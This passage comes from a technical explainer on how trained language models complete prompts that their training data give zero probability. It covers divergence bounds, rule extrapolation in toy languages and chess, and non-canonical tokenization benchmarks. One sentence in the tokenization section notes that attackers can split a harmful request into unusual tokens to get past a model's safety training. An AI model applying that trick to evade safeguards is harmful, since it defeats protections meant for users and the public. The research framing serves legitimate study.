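KL(p||q) ≤ log(2/(1−δ)) · (cᵐ + cᵐ⁺¹ + cᵐ⁺² + …) = log(2/(1−δ)) · cᵐ / (1 − c)

The geometric series has a finite sum, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a large enough m. With c = 0.1 and m = 10, the sum is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ nats, only slightly more than the contribution from failing at ten examples alone. So for any positive ε, there is one fixed model within ε of the source that never learns in context from m or more examples. If θ* has positive weight, a second geometric series, in powers of 1 − c₅, gives the same result.

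The proof shows that such a model exists, not that training is likely to produce it. Reizinger and colleagues note that even small Transformers learn in context although their loss is only close to optimal. Xie and colleagues trained networks on their synthetic data and tested them on prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, they found:

| Network | Validation loss | In-context accuracy (%) |
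|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8 |

The LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time, had a slightly higher loss than the two larger Transformers but much better accuracy. The difference between those two Transformers is weaker evidence, because their 95 per cent intervals overlap. All four networks learned in context to some degree, and the gaps in loss are far larger than those in the proof. The experiment therefore supports the more modest claim that a small difference in loss is a poor guide to in-context accuracy.

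### What a low divergence does guarantee

A low KL divergence has useful consequences for prompts that the source does produce. Pinsker's inequality covers every event, meaning any set of texts A:

|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ √( KL(p||q) / 2 )

with the divergence in nats. If it is 0.0002, no event can differ in probability by more than one percentage point. At two nats the limit reaches 1 and the inequality no longer says anything, so it is uninformative even for the neighbouring checkpoints above, at 7.4 nats per text.

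The inequality is consistent with the reversal from 99 to 1. Let A be the set of texts that begin with the rare prompt and continue with "no". A has probability 10⁻¹⁴ under the source and 0.99 × 10⁻¹² under the model, a difference of less than 10⁻¹². The difference is large only once a user types the prompt, because the prompt's own probability then no longer matters and the probability of "no" is 99 per cent under the model and 1 per cent under the source.

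Cao and Vempala also give an explicit limit for their tests of real against generated continuations. If a test looks at the next k tokens in documents of n tokens, its advantage, which is the average difference between how often it flags the two, is at most

√( k · KL(p||q) / (2n) )

Dividing by n makes this bound useful for long documents. If documents are 2,000 tokens long and the divergence is two bits (1.39 nats), a test of the next 20 tokens has an advantage of at most 0.083, whereas Pinsker's inequality for whole documents only limits the difference to 0.83.

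Cao and Vempala's main theorem starts from the loss instead of a known divergence. If a test has an advantage of α, reweighting the model's continuations with it can lower the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. So if moving from the best recurrent network of one size to the best of a slightly larger size lowers the loss by less than this amount, no test that a sufficiently small recurrent network can carry out has an advantage of α against the smaller model. They prove that trying two sizes is enough with probability at least 0.9, and that the required network size does not grow with document length. The theorem assumes that training finds the minimum loss for each size, which gradient descent may not do.

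Both results average over prefixes from the training distribution, so a test that reacts only to the rare prompt has an advantage of at most π(x)/n. For a prompt of probability 10⁻¹² and documents of 2,000 tokens, this bound is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is so small that almost any model passes the test.

Chen and colleagues study a different risk, that a model gives far too little probability to a good response. They show that the probability, under the source, of a response that the model underrates by a factor of N or more is at most

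KL(p||q) / (ln N − 1), for N above e

For a divergence of 0.01 nats and N = 1,000, this is about 0.0017. Such responses matter when a developer samples many answers and keeps the best one, because a badly underrated answer may never turn up. KL divergence is the average of the log ratio between source and model, whereas this probability describes the ratio's upper tail, so the divergence can fall while the probability rises. Chen and colleagues found that this sometimes happened during training in a graph-reasoning experiment. Their guarantee is also an average over prompts from the training distribution.

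### Similar predictions, different representations

A large difference between a model and its source can add little to the KL divergence when it occurs on rare prompts, or on tokens that the source rarely produces after a common prefix. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) uses the second case to construct models with almost the same predictions but very different internal representations.

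Some models, including autoregressive language models, turn the input into a vector, called its embedding, and also have a vector for every possible output. The inner product of the embedding and an output's vector is the score that the softmax receives for that output. If two such models have exactly the same conditional distributions for all inputs, and their vectors are varied enough, a linear transformation turns the embeddings of one into those of the other.

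An almost exact match does not guarantee even approximate agreement of this kind. In the construction, all the output vectors of the first model have the same length, and each input lies closest in direction to the vector of its most probable output. The second model permutes the output vectors and moves the inputs along with them, so different outputs become neighbours. If the output vectors are long, both models give nearly all the probability to the same output for every input. They rank the remaining outputs differently, but those have almost no probability. As Nielsen and colleagues increased the vectors' length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity between the embeddings, which is 1 for a perfect match, never rose above 0.001.

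They found a similar permutation in networks trained to classify photographs. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and their linear similarity was 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so although they illustrate the mechanism, their predictions were not nearly identical.

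A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), measures the distance between models' logits, their scores before the softmax. Closeness in logits does guarantee linearly similar representations. KL divergence bounds this distance if no probability is too close to zero, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. In experiments with synthetic data and images, a student network trained to match a teacher's probabilities could reproduce its predictions and still lose concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's representations. Students trained to match the logits kept more of these concepts.

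## What do trained networks do with prompts that their data rule out?

Small networks trained on artificial languages often complete impossible prompts in an orderly way. How they complete them varies with the architecture, the random starting parameters and any extra training. With artificial languages, researchers can list exactly which prompts the data exclude and check every completion against a rule.

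### Rule extrapolation in aⁿbⁿ

Reizinger and colleagues trained a small Transformer on the language aⁿbⁿ. Two rules define the language: a text has equal numbers of a's and b's (rule 1), and no a comes after a b (rule 2). The training set contained all 128 texts of up to 256 letters. The network had five layers, represented each token by only ten numbers, and went through the training set 50,000 times.

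They then tested it on prompts of eight letters. Of the 256 such prompts, only five can begin a text in the language: eight a's, or four to seven a's followed by b's. The other 251 have probability zero. Most of them already break rule 2. The other four, such as "aaabbbbb", have their letters in the right order but too many b's, so the numbers can become equal only if an a follows a b. All 251 can still be completed in a way that satisfies rule 1. The score for rule extrapolation is the share of zero-probability prompts that the network completes with equal numbers of a's and b's.

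Across 20 training runs that differed only in random seed, the score averaged 43.7 per cent and ranged from 33.9 to 62.9 per cent. Untrained networks scored zero. Because the training loss gives these completions no weight, Reizinger and colleagues attribute the score to inductive bias, meaning whatever leads training to one model rather than another when both fit the data equally well.

### The same network with an adversary and an oracle

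The theorem does not guarantee that this particular Transformer can combine a low loss with very different scores, so Reizinger and colleagues tested this by training two more versions of it with an extra loss term. They generated texts that began with an impossible prompt of eight letters and applied the extra term only to the letters after the prompt. Each text had one a or one b too many in the adversarial version, and equal numbers of each in the oracle version.

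Neither version trained the network to produce the impossible prompts themselves. The extra term also did not conflict with the ordinary loss. Every extension of an impossible prompt is also impossible, so the extra term applies only where the ordinary loss has zero weight, and a single list of conditionals can minimize both.

| Training | Validation loss (± standard deviation) | Average score on impossible prompts (%) | Range (%) |
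|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 ± 0.0011 | 43.7 | 33.9–62.9 |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 ± 0.0009 | 0 | 0–0 |
| Oracle | 0.0199 ± 0.0003 | 83 | 63.4–100 |

The same architecture can thus balance nearly all impossible prompts or none of them, with little change in its loss on the real language.

The three losses are close but not equal, although Reizinger and colleagues describe them as the same minimum. If the 128 texts are equally frequent, the entropy is ln 128 ≈ 4.85 nats per text. Training programs usually pad short texts to a common length, here 257 tokens including the end token. If the average includes the padding, the lowest possible loss is 4.85/257 ≈ 0.0189 nats per token. On these assumptions, the ordinary network is about 0.7 nats per text above the minimum, the adversarial one 0.9 and the oracle one 0.3, so none of them is a perfect model. The version with the lowest loss also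 has the highest score for rule extrapolation, but a comparison of architectures, described below, points the other way.

### How much credit for stopping?

A network can score 27.5 per cent on the impossible prompts without counting anything, so zero is too low a baseline for judging the score of 43.7 per cent. Of the 251 prompts, 69 already contain four a's and four b's, and a network that always ends the text at once, like the stopping model in our earlier example, gets all of these right.

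Another 89 prompts have more a's than b's, so they need extra b's. The remaining 93 have more b's than a's, so they need extra a's. In the training data an a never follows a b, and every impossible prompt contains a b. A network that followed this pattern on impossible prompts would never add an a, so it could balance at most 69 + 89 = 158 of the 251 prompts, or 62.9 per cent. The best ordinary run also scored 62.9 per cent. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that this run balanced every prompt it could without adding an a, and failed on the rest.

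Such a network would follow rule 2 as far as the prompt allowed, but break rule 1. This counts as failure under the score, although the data don't determine which rule should take priority. Other regular behaviour also counts as failure. Given "aabaa", a network might add "bb" to match the last block of a's. The whole text would then have four a's and three b's, which breaks rule 1, but the completion follows a pattern that fits every training text. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a network completes impossible prompts at random.

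### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros and colleagues introduced the term "rule extrapolation" and extended the test to six languages. Each language combines two rules. The test prompts break rule 2 in a way that no completion can fix, but a completion can still satisfy rule 1. The researchers compared the Transformer with four other architectures. The LSTM carries a memory forward as it reads, and the xLSTM is a recent extension with a larger memory. Mamba also carries a memory forward but can select which information to keep. The linear model is much simpler and did not learn any of the languages.

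The table shows the share of impossible prompts that the models completed in line with rule 1, averaged over five runs. The chance column shows the share expected from a model that gives every next token, including the end token, the same probability.

| Language | Rule 1 | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any string with an even number of a's | even number of a's | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.862 | 0.679 | 0.591 | 0.445 |
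| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 0.500 | 0.513 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.067 |
| aⁿbⁿ | equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.154 | 0.275 | 0.376 | 0.438 | 0.296 | 0.657 |
| Nested round and square brackets | square brackets paired and nested | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.543 | 0.689 | 0.644 | 0.980 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.116 | 0.099 | 0.187 |
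| Paired round and square brackets, not always nested | square brackets paired | 0.127 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.767 | 0.684 | 0.980 |

The first two languages are regular, meaning a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize them. The LSTM does best on both, though the xLSTM ties with it on the second. The Transformer does best on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and nested brackets, and is just behind the LSTM on the last language. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that no architecture is best on every language.

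On aⁿbⁿ, the LSTM, the xLSTM and Mamba all reached a test loss of 0.019, which agrees with the minimum estimated above. The Transformer had a higher loss, 0.022, but also a higher rule-extrapolation score. So across architectures, a better fit to the language did not go with more rule extrapolation.

The linear model's results help explain some of the other scores. On aⁿbⁿ it ended every text immediately and scored 0.275 (69 out of 251). Mamba's 0.296 is hardly better, even though it is nearly twice the chance level. The aⁿbⁿcⁿ prompts have five letters, so they cannot contain equal numbers of a, b and c, and stopping immediately always fails. The Transformer's 0.187, though low, is therefore good evidence that it sometimes balances the letters.

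The high scores on brackets come from an easier task. Each prompt begins with a closing round bracket, which no continuation can match, followed by an opening square bracket and a matched sequence. To satisfy rule 1, the network only has to close the square bracket and stop. The square bracket also needs closing in a similar reachable prompt that begins with an opening round bracket, so a network whose output depended little on the first token would do well on both.

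The Transformer scored low on the regular languages for a different reason. It also failed on possible prompts, where the data determine which completions are correct. On the second language, it satisfied rule 1 after only 15.8 per cent of these prompts, compared with 100 per cent for the LSTM, although their test losses were similar (0.039 and 0.037). Both languages require keeping track of whether a count is odd or even, which is known to be hard for Transformers. Since the Transformer did not learn the rule where the data enforce it, its scores on prompts that the data rule out are weak evidence about whether it would extend a rule it had learned.

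### How firm are the rankings?

Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy for each rule, not the accuracy at a stage of training fixed in advance, because small changes in loss can accompany large changes in accuracy. But selecting the best value on the test prompts themselves raises the scores, most of all for networks whose accuracy fluctuates a lot. They also count only completions that reach an end token. Both choices may help explain why the Transformer scores 0.657 on aⁿbⁿ here but 0.437 in the earlier study, where it also had five layers instead of seven.

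The two studies also define chance accuracy differently. The earlier one uses the accuracy of an untrained network, which is zero, while the later one uses the accuracy of a model that picks the next token at random, which is 0.154 on aⁿbⁿ. About four fifths of that 0.154 comes from the 69 prompts that are already balanced. Always stopping immediately scores 0.275, which makes it a more demanding baseline than either.

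The main results use greedy decoding, in which the network always continues with its most probable token. When Mészáros and colleagues sampled from the probabilities instead, the LSTM appeared to do best overall. Greedy decoding can turn a preference of 51 to 49 into the same completion every time, whereas sampling shows how weak the preference is. Greedy completions are therefore not enough to rank the architectures' conditional distributions.

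Other checks were more reassuring. They tried three learning rates and two optimization algorithms, and with the best settings for each architecture, the LSTM still led on the regular languages and the Transformer on the others. Making the Transformer larger did not noticeably improve its performance on the regular languages. But all these networks were small enough to train on a single graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, and results varied widely between runs. For example, the LSTM's average of 0.376 on aⁿbⁿ has a standard deviation of 0.209.

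### The order in which networks learn the rules

Mészáros and colleagues tracked how the rules develop in one Transformer trained on aⁿbⁿ by computing, at intervals during training, the probability it gave to every eight-letter text. At first the network spread probability roughly evenly over all 256 texts. It then concentrated it on the nine texts in which all a's come before all b's, and only later on "aaaabbbb", the only one of the nine with equal numbers of a's and b's. An LSTM went through the same stages more quickly. Mamba favoured texts with the right order even before training.

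Mészáros and colleagues interpret this sequence as a preference for simple rules, since putting a's before b's takes less computation than counting them. They propose a formal prior based on the same idea. But the observation concerns texts that the network generates from the beginning, and the loss fully determines what their probabilities should be at the end of training. It shows which rule the network learns first on possible texts, but does not directly explain why the network later keeps to the equal-numbers rule after a prompt has broken the order.

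### What people do with the same prompts

An impossible prompt may have no obviously right completion. Mészáros and colleagues also ran an online pilot study with 14 people, who saw three example texts from a language and then completed a few impossible prompts. For aⁿbⁿ, the examples were "aabb", "aaabbb" and "aaaaaabbbbbb", and one of the prompts was "abaa". Among the valid answers, 41.5 per cent of the completed texts had equal numbers of a's and b's, and in 62.3 per cent the added letters kept a's before b's.

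On the first regular language, the participants kept the number of a's even 65.4 per cent of the time. Four of the five prompts already had an even number, so somebody who left every answer blank would have scored 80 per cent. The prompts also differed from those the networks received, and were mostly shorter. Mészáros and colleagues say the study is only meant to give an intuition, and its results cannot be used to judge whether people or networks are better at the task. The study does show that equal numbers is not the only completion people find natural.

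### Prompts with grammatical errors

Other grammar experiments have produced less orderly completions. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes GPT-style networks trained on texts from artificial context-free grammars, which generate nested structures like those of programming languages. The researchers changed tokens at random positions in the beginnings of grammatical texts, then had the networks continue them. Networks trained only on correct texts were "not so robust" to these mistakes.

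Networks trained partly on damaged texts instead learned what the researchers call a mode switch. After a damaged beginning they continued with more mistakes, and they generated damaged texts about as often as the training data contained them. The data did not leave the answer open here, because damaged beginnings had positive probability and were often followed by more damage. A network that produced further errors was therefore fitting its data correctly. When the researchers gave more weight to the network's most probable tokens, it recovered well from damaged beginnings even if all its training texts had been damaged.

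Networks can also fail on prompts that are possible but difficult. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained small Transformers on context-free grammars and tested how well they predicted the same component of a text after different prefixes. Longer prefixes did not affect the predictions, but deeply nested ones made them worse. Deeply nested prefixes are grammatical but rare, so the loss gives them a small but nonzero weight. A failure on an unusual prompt may come from the difficulty of the computation, and does not by itself show that the data allowed several answers.

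### A missing entry in an XOR rule

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested whether a Transformer can work out part of a rule without direct supervision on that part. The rule governs a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together at each step. The main experiment uses 101 cells and the XOR (parity) rule, under which a cell's next value is 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so the rule can be written as a table with eight entries.

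Gray left out the loss wherever a particular pattern occurred, so the network still saw the pattern in its input but never received the correct output for it. Guessing from similar patterns gives the wrong answer. For example, if the missing pattern is 111, the correct output is 1, but the three closest patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all have output 0. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity to the training examples must fail in this way.

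The network predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next, so a wrong output for the missing entry could cause a later error where the loss did apply. For instance, the cells 0 1 1 1 0, with zeros on both sides, should become 1 0 1 0 1. If the network outputs 0 for the pattern 111, it gets 1 0 0 0 1 instead. The second cell and its neighbors are then 1 0 0 instead of 1 0 1, so the cell's next value will be 1 instead of 0. This error raises the loss because the correct pattern at that cell, 1 0 1, is not the hidden one.

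A two-layer Transformer often recovered the hidden entry. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded, reaching at least 70 per cent accuracy on that entry. All eight successes came from two of the eight entries. For the other six, Gray trained networks for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Every run succeeded for four of these entries, but only three of ten did for 000 and four of ten for 111. Gray confirmed that two networks with perfect accuracy computed a function with the structure of XOR.

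Gray's own calculation indicates that the data did determine the answer. A single step cannot determine the hidden outputs, but two steps give on average about 31 equations for 12.5 unknown outputs, and the solution was unique in every case. The correct entry therefore gave a lower loss than wrong ones, and the network found it from indirect evidence.

The network passed probabilities from one step to the next instead of exact zeros and ones, which leaves a small loophole. In principle, it could output 0.2 for every hidden cell and then treat 0.2 as a 1 at the next step. All its supervised predictions would be correct, but its answer for the hidden entry would count as wrong. Rounding the predictions before feeding them back prevents this. In a related automaton, Gray found that 10 of 60 runs with rounding still recovered entries that a vote among the three most similar patterns would get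 wrong.

The comparison with one-step training is more informative about non-identifiability. Gray ran it on an automaton in which each cell depends on five cells, with 8 of the 32 patterns hidden:

| Training | Average accuracy on hidden patterns (%) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, probabilities fed back | 96.7 | 10 of 10 |
| Four steps, rounded predictions fed back | 65.5 | 1 of 10 |
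| One step | 63.1 | 0 of 10 |

Always giving the most common output among the hidden patterns would score 62.5 per cent. With one-step training, the loss did not constrain the network's outputs for the hidden patterns, and the network did no better than this constant guess.

### Combining operators in a new way

Gray's second experiment is closer to rule extrapolation. It uses ordinary autoregressive training on short calculations with whole numbers from 0 to 63 and seven operators, such as XOR, AND and a bit shift. The network receives five numbers, a, b, c, d and u. It has to work out which two operators turn a, b and c into d, then write out a calculation that applies the same operators with u in place of c. Gray trained on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operators, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this with each pair held out.

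When only the missing pair can explain the five numbers in a prompt, no training text begins with those numbers, so the training loss does not determine the completion. The network completed these prompts correctly 41.8 per cent of the time, averaged over all 49 choices of the missing pair. The best similarity-based method averaged 4.3 per cent. The network's accuracy was 73.2 per cent when the missing pair was XOR followed by OR, and 9.2 per cent for the hardest pair. Its accuracy on the trained pairs was between 88 and 94 per cent whichever pair was missing.

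Each operator in the missing pair occurred in other pairs, so the network could succeed by learning the operators separately and combining them. A network that treated every pair as a separate case could in principle fit the same data and fail completely on the missing one. On four pairs that Gray examined closely, accuracy was 1.6 to 4.6 times as high when the network wrote out the intermediate steps as when it only had to name the operators.

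### One training set, two rules

The experiments so far each scored completions against one preferred rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used training data that fit two rules equally well, so one can check which rule each network follows. The task is to turn an English statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. A network could move either the first auxiliary in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. For "The dog can swim", both rules give "Can the dog swim?" For "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?", while the second gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

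The researchers trained 79 autoregressive Transformers on sentences for which the two rules agree. All 79 reached perfect accuracy on new sentences of that kind. On sentences that distinguish the rules, they split into two clusters, one that mostly moved the first auxiliary and one that mostly moved the main clause's auxiliary. Classifiers that the researchers trained on strings of parentheses also formed clusters. The training data left the answer open, and different networks learned different but systematic answers.

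Training may also favour the unwanted rule consistently. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, analysed models that solve a problem in steps and can read everything they have written so far. Such a model can fit its training data by relying on text irrelevant to the current step, but this shortcut fails when that text changes. They show that a bias towards simplicity can select the shortcut even though the model can represent the correct rule that its developers intended.

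### Chess positions removed from the data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, repeated the test of rule extrapolation on a much larger network, with 270 million parameters. The network was trained on about 528 million positions from online games and the moves that the chess program Stockfish recommended for them. Given a description of a position, it predicts the best move, and nothing restricts it to legal moves.

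Before training, the researchers removed all positions, about 2.5 million, in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions, which arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece, therefore had probability zero in the training data. The researchers also tested shuffled starting positions and artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

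| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Shuffled start (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

A model with the same loss could play perfectly on ordinary boards and make an illegal move whenever there was a third queen. The trained network instead made legal moves on at least 90% of boards in every group. One likely reason is that a queen moves the same way however many queens are on the board, so what the network learned from ordinary positions still applies to most of its input.

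The quality of the network's moves declined more than their legality. On the boards full of knights and rooks, nine in ten moves were legal, but only one in fifty was Stockfish's first choice. The other percentages in that column are harder to compare because a starting position has many good moves, while an endgame may have only one. On a separate set of puzzles with excluded piece combinations, which usually have one right move, the network matched Stockfish's choice 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent on ordinary puzzles. Its only four illegal moves on the puzzles with excluded combinations each moved a piece that was shielding the network's king from attack.

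The network also played complete games of standard chess against versions of Stockfish. Pawns sometimes became queens in these games, and 0.29 per cent of the positions in which the network had to move were of a kind excluded from its training data.

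## Do real language models ever receive zero-probability prompts?

The prompts in these experiments were impossible because researchers had invented a language or deleted chess positions. In natural text, almost any string has some chance of appearing, because people make typing errors, paste unrelated things together and write nonsense on purpose. One could therefore object that exact zeros occur only in toy languages, and that the theorem doesn't apply to real models. The answer depends on whether "the data" means the training corpus, the source behind the corpus or the prompts a model receives in use.

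### The corpus, the source and the prompts in use

A training corpus is a finite list of texts, and its distribution gives probability zero to any text not on the list. Nearly every long prompt therefore has probability zero. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens can contain at most about one in 30 billion of them. The training loss is an average over the corpus, so the theorem applies to it without any assumption about where the texts came from. But the theorem isn't very informative in this case, because a model with the lowest possible loss on the corpus would generate only training texts.

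The source is an idealized process from which the corpus is assumed to be a random sample. Test loss, KL divergence and perfect generalization are all defined relative to it. If a prompt is missing from the corpus, its probability under the source may be zero or just small, and we can't tell which from the corpus. The objection is therefore reasonable for a prompt in ordinary language, because nobody can show that the source would never produce it. In that case, it is safer to apply the result for very unlikely prompts.

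The prompts that users, programs, testers and attackers submit follow their own distribution, which does not enter the pretraining loss. That distribution determines how often an undetermined completion matters. A prompt with zero probability under the source can be common in use, for example if a faulty program sends it a million times a day.

The objection is about the source, so answering it requires prompts that the source cannot produce no matter how much people write, and tokenizers make such prompts possible.

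### Splits that a tokenizer never makes

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters or bytes and merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed, ordered list of rules until no rule applies. The same text therefore always gives the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization. GPT-2's tokenizer, for instance, turns "the" into a single token. The word can also be spelled with other tokens in the vocabulary, as "th" + "e", "t" + "he" or "t" + "h" + "e", but the tokenizer never produces these sequences. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, point out that such sequences will not appear in any training corpus, "no matter how large".

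"th" + "e" is a zero-probability prompt only if it also never begins the tokenization of a longer text. Vieira and colleagues prove that, under byte-pair encoding, every beginning of a canonical sequence is itself canonical. Since "th" + "e" is not canonical, no canonical sequence begins with it, and its prefix probability is exactly zero. This holds even for words that start with the same letters, such as "them" and "thesis", which the tokenizer does not build from "th" + "e".

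The proof covers only the merge rules. Real tokenizers first cut the text into chunks at spaces and punctuation, which creates a few exceptions. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2's tokenizer encodes two line breaks as one token at the end of a text but as two tokens before a letter. Two separate line-break tokens are therefore not canonical by themselves, although some canonical sequences begin with them. Splits inside an ordinary word do not create such exceptions.

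Impossible splits vastly outnumber possible ones. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary. The canonical split is "Tok" + "ens". The paper's abstract can be split in more than 10²⁶⁷ ways.

Some training methods remove these zeros by splitting the same text into tokens in different ways, so that every split used in training has positive probability. BPE-dropout skips merges at random during training, so the model sees many splits of the same word. According to *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V3 randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks. Cutting texts in the middle of a word, tokenizing the pieces separately and rejoining them would have a similar effect.

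### How a model comes to read an impossible split

A program that passes tokens directly to the model can submit "the" as "th" + "e", but someone typing into a chat window cannot, because the tokenizer merges the letters first. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, mention two practical cases: developers sometimes prune or replace a tokenizer after training, which changes how the same text is split, and attackers can choose unusual splits of a harmful request to get past a model's safety training.

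Models also produce such splits themselves. A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so each step has a small chance of producing a non-canonical token, and the chance of at least one grows with the length of the text. Once a model generates a split the tokenizer would never produce, it generates the rest of the text from a zero-probability prefix.

A result from Vieira and colleagues can be used to estimate how often this happens. They prove that removing all non-canonical sequences from a model and rescaling the rest lowers its KL divergence from the source by exactly −log₂ Z bits, where Z is the share of the model's generated texts that are canonical. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was about 1.4 bits per text, which implies that Z is about 0.38. More than half of the texts it generates without a prompt therefore contain at least one impossible split. For the smallest GPT-2,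 with texts of at most 1,024 tokens, the reduction was 1.9 bits, which implies that nearly three quarters do.

Geh and colleagues found that most of the non-canonical sequences in their samples were not English, and that many were code or used special characters. They also found English examples, such as the rare word "Hypnopaturist", for which Gemma assigned 99.5 per cent of the probability to a non-canonical split and 0.04 per cent to the canonical one.

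### Scrambled tokens on twenty benchmarks

The theorem allows a model to answer questions perfectly in canonical form and produce gibberish for every other split of the same questions. To see how trained models behave, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, 11 with multiple-choice questions and nine with short or free answers. Each model received the questions in canonical form, in a random split finer than the canonical one, and as single characters. The table shows the average share of its canonical score that each model kept.

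| Model | Random splits: all benchmarks (%) | Random splits: multiple choice (%) | Random splits: short answers (%) | Single characters: all benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 85.6 | 90.3 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 62.0 |

On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from 87.3 to 81.2 per cent when the prompts were split into tokens at random. Qwen still wrote its answers in canonical tokens. Scores generally declined as the splits became finer.

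These percentages somewhat overstate the models' performance because they do not subtract the score expected from guessing. The Winograd benchmark offers two options per question, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. Qwen scored 45.8 with single characters, no better than chance, but this counts as keeping 63 per cent of its canonical score of 72.4. The short-answer results are better evidence because guessing affects them less.

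In a few tasks, an impossible split worked better than the canonical one. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100" + "000" + "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as in 1,000,000, Llama's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. Splitting program code into single characters raised the model's accuracy in choosing the right description of the code from 68.6 to 82.9 per cent.

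### Why base models break down

Base models, which have only gone through pretraining, did much worse. Zheng and colleagues gave them instructions split into single characters and measured what share of the words in their answers were among the 10,000 most common English words. The best base model scored 0.317. When asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear". Models from the same families answered fluently after further training, and most of the improvement came from instruction tuning, the stage right after pretraining.

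To find out which part of that stage matters, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, in several ways. With the usual procedure, its spelling score on single-character prompts was 0.786. The model also answered fluently when the loss covered the instruction as well as the response, or when plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replaced the special markers between turns. But the score dropped to 0.070 when they removed all markers and joined each instruction to its response. It was 0.181 when they kept the markers but split ordinary responses in two and used the first part as the "instruction". The model apparently has to learn that the text before the marker and the text after it are separate turns. The markers alone are not enough, since the base models in the first test had also received prompts with "Question" and "Answer" labels.

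Two further tests suggest a reason. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated a word given in a non-canonical split 90.8 and 92.0 per cent of the time, so both recognized the word. The second test asked them to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing an actual misspelling and a correct word in a non-canonical split. They scored 48.2 and 55.8 per cent, close to guessing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat an unusual split as a spelling mistake. A base model continues the text in the same style, with more mistakes, much as the networks trained on damaged grammar continued a damaged beginning with more damage. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write a clean answer whatever the question looks like.

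If this is right, the base model's nonsense is a sensible continuation of a text full of errors. Similarly, adding b's after "aba" without restoring the order is sensible under one rule but not under another. If both stages of training used only canonical tokens, neither loss gave any weight to these prompts, yet the second stage completely changed the completions. However, the two versions also differ on ordinary prompts, so they are not an example of two models with the same loss.

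### Weaker results outside English

The benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?* were mostly in English. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar test in July 2026 on 27 languages and six tasks, and often found larger losses. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost on average 24 per cent of its canonical score, Qwen3-8B 11 per cent and Gemma-3-12B 10 per cent. With single characters, the losses were 41, 16 and 21 per cent.

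Performance dropped more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. A different split usually also makes the prompt longer, which alone could explain the drop. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated one benchmark with splits within 5 per cent of the canonical length, and most of the gap remained. Larger models did slightly better. On a reading task, the drop was 14.6 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 10.8 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter one.

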